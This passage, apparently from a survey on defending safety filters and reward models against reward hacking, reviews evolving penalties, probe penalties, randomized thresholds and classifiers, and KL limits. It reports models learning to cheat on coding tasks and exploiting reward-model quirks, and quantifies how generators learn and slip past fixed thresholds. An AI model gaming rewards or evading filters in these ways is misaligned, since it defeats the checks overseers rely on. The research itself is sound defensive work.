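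*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shortens this delay. Every five training steps, a language model checks 32 recent outputs for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward. It can write one new penalty each time, and a smaller model applies all current penalties to every output. The system drops a penalty when the generator no longer triggers it.

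They tested this on mental-health counselling and story writing. With the reward model alone, the generator's scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. About 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With the penalties, the results were better at the best point in training and at the end:

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
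|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Benchmark scores still fell slightly after their peak. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but this did not prevent reward hacking. The changing penalties gave better results than training on the retrained reward model alone. Their experiments concern answer quality, so the method might work differently on rare and serious harms, which a sample of 32 outputs would usually miss.

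Wong and colleagues found another limit on retraining. They built a probe from the outputs of three runs in which the model learned to cheat, then repeated those runs using the probe to penalize the model. The model never learned to cheat, and the probe's scores didn't drift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as an ordinary probe's. A filter fitted closely to one training run may be less reliable in the next, even when the task is the same.

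*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids collecting new labels, which are expensive, by giving more weight to the existing labelled examples that most resemble the current generator's outputs. It reports a higher final reward than standard training. But reweighting can't teach the filter about a kind of output that no one has labelled. For video generators, *CoRe* (2026) keeps retraining part of the reward model on real videos and the generator's latest samples, so that the reward model's training data keep up with the generator.

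### Randomizing the threshold

A generator can learn exactly where a fixed threshold is. If the threshold varies slightly at random each time the filter runs, an output just below the average threshold will sometimes fail, so training favors outputs that leave a margin.

The earlier model of a generator with scattered scores also gives the size of that margin, because the mathematics is the same when the threshold varies instead of the scores. With a/R = 0.05, a generator whose scores vary by only 0.01 does best by aiming 0.04 below a fixed threshold. If the threshold itself varies with a standard deviation of 1, the best target is 2.04 below its average. If the average threshold is one half, the filter's estimated probability of harm at the target falls from 49% to 12%.

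A fixed threshold two units lower would have almost the same effect on this generator. A random threshold blocks fewer safe outputs within that two-unit range, but it also passes some outputs it should block. An output one unit above the average threshold has a 16% chance of passing. If the system draws a new threshold for each retry, the same output has an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, so the system should draw one threshold per request.

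Economists and computer scientists have studied this idea for people who try to influence a decision about themselves. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which candidates with a score of at least 50 are qualified, and raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. A cut-off of 52 accepts exactly the qualified candidates, but those at 50 and 51 waste effort reaching it. If the chance of acceptance instead rises in equal steps from zero at 48 to one at 51, no one gains by raising their score. However, this rule wrongly accepts a third of candidates at 49 and wrongly rejects a third of those at 50.

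Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general assumptions about what it takes to change a score, the best random rule leaves candidates with no reason to change theirs, if wasted effort counts as a loss. They also show that this rule is unstable. Once candidates stop adjusting their scores, the college can make fewer mistakes by returning to a fixed cut-off, and the next candidates will start adjusting again. This may be less of a problem for an AI developer, who could use random thresholds during training and a fixed one afterwards, because a generator that has stopped training can't adapt to the change.

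A filter can also choose at random between two classifiers. Geary and Gouk (2025) tested this in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, using pairs of decision trees on data about credit, card fraud and house prices. When changing one's data was neither very easy nor very hard, the random pair's largest gain in accuracy over the best single tree was 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Pairs worked best when both trees were accurate but fooling one didn't also fool the other. Adding more trees helped little.

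Keeping a single classifier secret worked at first, but on the card-fraud data the advantage disappeared within 100 shared observations. Secrecy would probably fail even faster against a generator in training, because it can receive so many verdicts. Each of Baldo and colleagues' runs used about 100,000 scored outputs.

No published study seems to have tested random thresholds on a language model trained against a safety filter. The closest evidence comes from Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors, whose random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit. Those errors were unrelated to the text, whereas a filter with a random threshold still makes systematic mistakes about content, so an unsafe output that scores below every possible threshold will always pass.

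### Limits on KL divergence

A tighter limit on KL divergence keeps the generator closer to the base policy, and so to the outputs on which developers originally tested the filter. As with best-of-n, though, a modest KL limit gives little protection against rare filter mistakes. Suppose that, one time in a million, the base policy produces a harmful output that the filter misses. The table gives the largest share of the generator's outputs that such misses could make up under different KL limits.

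| KL limit | Largest possible share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 3.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 76% |

The third limit is the divergence the generator needs to pass the filter every time on a prompt where only 2.3% of the base policy's outputs pass. A limit loose enough to allow that improvement also allows the harmful output to reach almost a third of the total. Whether it reaches that share depends on how much reward it earns. Methods that penalize unfamiliar outputs directly, such as pessimistic versions of best-of-n, are better suited to rare mistakes of this kind.

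Recent experiments give little reason to rely on a KL penalty alone. Wong and colleagues used one, but without a monitor their model still learned to cheat every time on the standard coding problems. Baldo and colleagues also included a KL term in training, but phrases that the reward model scored highly spread anyway. A much stronger penalty might have prevented both, but it might also have prevented the models from learning the task.

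A KL penalty may make training less effective at reducing harm. When Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B on the distance reward with a KL penalty of 0.05, harm fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, compared with 0.03 in the original experiment. They also changed the algorithm, so the penalty may not be the reason.
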